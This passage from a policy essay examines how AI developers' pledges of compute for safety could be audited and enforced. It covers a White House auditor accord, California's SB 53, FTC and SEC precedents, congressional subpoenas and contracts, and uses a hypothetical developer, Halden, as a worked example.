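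In December, the White House announced that the companies are to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month, and that minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, reports that board reviews are also due in January, and lists SpaceX, xAI's owner, among the six companies.

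The reported commitments don't specify any amount of compute, staff or money for safety. They do include a promise to form safety teams, which is a loose kind of resource pledge. It sets no minimum size, so a company could keep it by giving three existing employees new titles. It also doesn't define a team, so people could argue about whether one exists, as they did over OpenAI's Preparedness team.

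The Accord could still help check resource pledges because it will put an outside auditor in each company. The January standards could require companies to list their public pledges and record what they have delivered, so that auditors could compare both with the logs. If the standards cover only how companies test and control their models, auditors could do everything required of them without checking what chips the safety team received.

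Each company will choose its own auditor, and an auditor who wants to keep a client has a reason to be lenient. Companies also choose their financial auditors, but those auditors work to established standards and can be sued or lose their licences if they approve false accounts. AI auditors don't yet face comparable penalties. According to Open Magazine, the White House was considering making the framework binding, which could change this.

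### State laws on safety frameworks

Announcing a pledge publicly doesn't usually make it legally enforceable. No AI developer appears to have faced a legal penalty for breaking a pledge of resources for safety, so legal enforcement is largely untested.

Dean and Larsen would begin with California's SB 53, a law in force since January 2026. It requires large frontier developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to follow it. If a developer breaks its framework, the state's attorney general can sue and a court can fine the developer. If Halden wrote its pledge of 10,000 chips into its framework, the pledge would become a legal duty. Some safety staff who reported a breach would also have legal protection, which OpenAI's anonymous witnesses could not rely on in 2024.

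But under SB 53, a developer can choose whether to include a resource pledge in its framework, and can later change the framework if it publishes its reasons. The fine is also small, at most $1 million per violation. At $2.50 per GPU-hour, that would buy 400,000 GPU-hours, less than half a percent of the 88 million that Halden owes each year. A company that cared only about money would pay the fine rather than provide the compute. The embarrassment of losing such a case might well matter more than the fine.

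SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. This could cover an announcement that a company was giving safety a fifth of its compute when it wasn't. Dean and Larsen want companies to state in each disclosure that they aren't misclassifying capabilities research or using compute outside the audit. A company that did either would then have made a false statement rather than merely left something out. Dean and Larsen think this would lead chief executives and boards to check the figures carefully before publishing.

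### Consumer and securities law

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer-protection agency, can act against companies that deceive their customers, including by breaking promises. In 2011 Facebook settled FTC charges that it had broken its privacy promises and accepted an order governing its conduct. It paid no fine then, but in 2019 it paid $5 billion for violating the order. The FTC could treat a safety pledge similarly, though the first case might well end with an order rather than a payment.

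The agency would have to show that the claim mattered to customers. Facebook users obviously care who can read their messages, but it is harder to argue that someone chose ChatGPT because OpenAI had promised compute for aligning superintelligence. A broken promise also isn't necessarily deceptive, since the company may have meant to keep it and later changed its mind. Claims about the present are easier to test. OpenAI told senators in July 2024 that it was still upholding its commitment, and its records would show whether that was accurate.

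Once a company sells shares to the public, it also has to avoid misleading investors. In 2022 the US Securities and Exchange Commission sued Vale, a Brazilian mining company, over what it had told investors about the safety of its dams, one of which had collapsed in 2019 and killed 270 people. Vale paid about $56 million to settle. The case concerned safety claims, not a promise of resources, but it shows that such claims can be expensive when they appear in documents that investors read.

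For this reason, Dean and Larsen would like compute disclosures to move into companies' financial filings. Anthropic has been subject to the rules for such filings since its listing in November 2026. Its prospectus called the founders' giving pledges voluntary and revocable, which made it very hard for an investor to complain later that the founders hadn't kept them. Lawyers would probably add similar words to any compute pledge in a filing.

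Shareholders are also an odd choice to enforce a pledge. If Halden gave its alignment team only half of the promised chips and used the rest to build a more profitable product, its share price might rise. Investors could sue only if they had lost money, most likely because an accident or a scandal had revealed the shortfall, and by then the safety research would be years late.

### Subpoenas and contracts

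Congress can subpoena company records that no law requires the company to publish. The journalist Kelsey Piper has called for Congress to subpoena Anthropic for METR's full findings, and Mowshowitz supports the idea. A committee could also subpoena OpenAI's 2023 inventory and its compute budgets since then. The five senators who wrote to OpenAI in 2024 sent a letter that the company could answer without giving a number. A subpoena could establish whether OpenAI provided less compute than it pledged, though it wouldn't force the company to make up the difference.

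A contract could allow a pledge to be both audited and enforced without any new law, but the recipient has to be someone other than the company. OpenAI's Superalignment team couldn't sue OpenAI for chips because it was part of OpenAI. American courts sometimes enforce a promise that someone reasonably relied on, so an individual researcher might argue that the pledge had persuaded her to stay, as Leike suggested it did for some. But she would have to prove what she personally had lost, and a shortage of chips for her experiments would be hard to put a price on.

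Suppose Halden instead signs a contract with a university, promising the university's alignment researchers a tenth of the pledged compute, or 8.8 million GPU-hours a year. Halden must pay $2.50 for each GPU-hour it fails to deliver, which is close to what the university would pay to rent the chips elsewhere. If Halden delivers nothing in a year, it owes $22 million, or 22 times the largest fine for a single violation of SB 53, and the university can use the money to rent chips from another supplier. Halden could also cover work inside the company by agreeing to pay an outside safety fund for each promised GPU-hour that its own team doesn't receive.

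Someone still has to be willing to enforce the contract, and a university that hopes for another grant may quietly accept a shortfall. It would help to give the right to sue to an organisation that receives nothing from the developer, and to require the auditor to send that organisation the figures directly.
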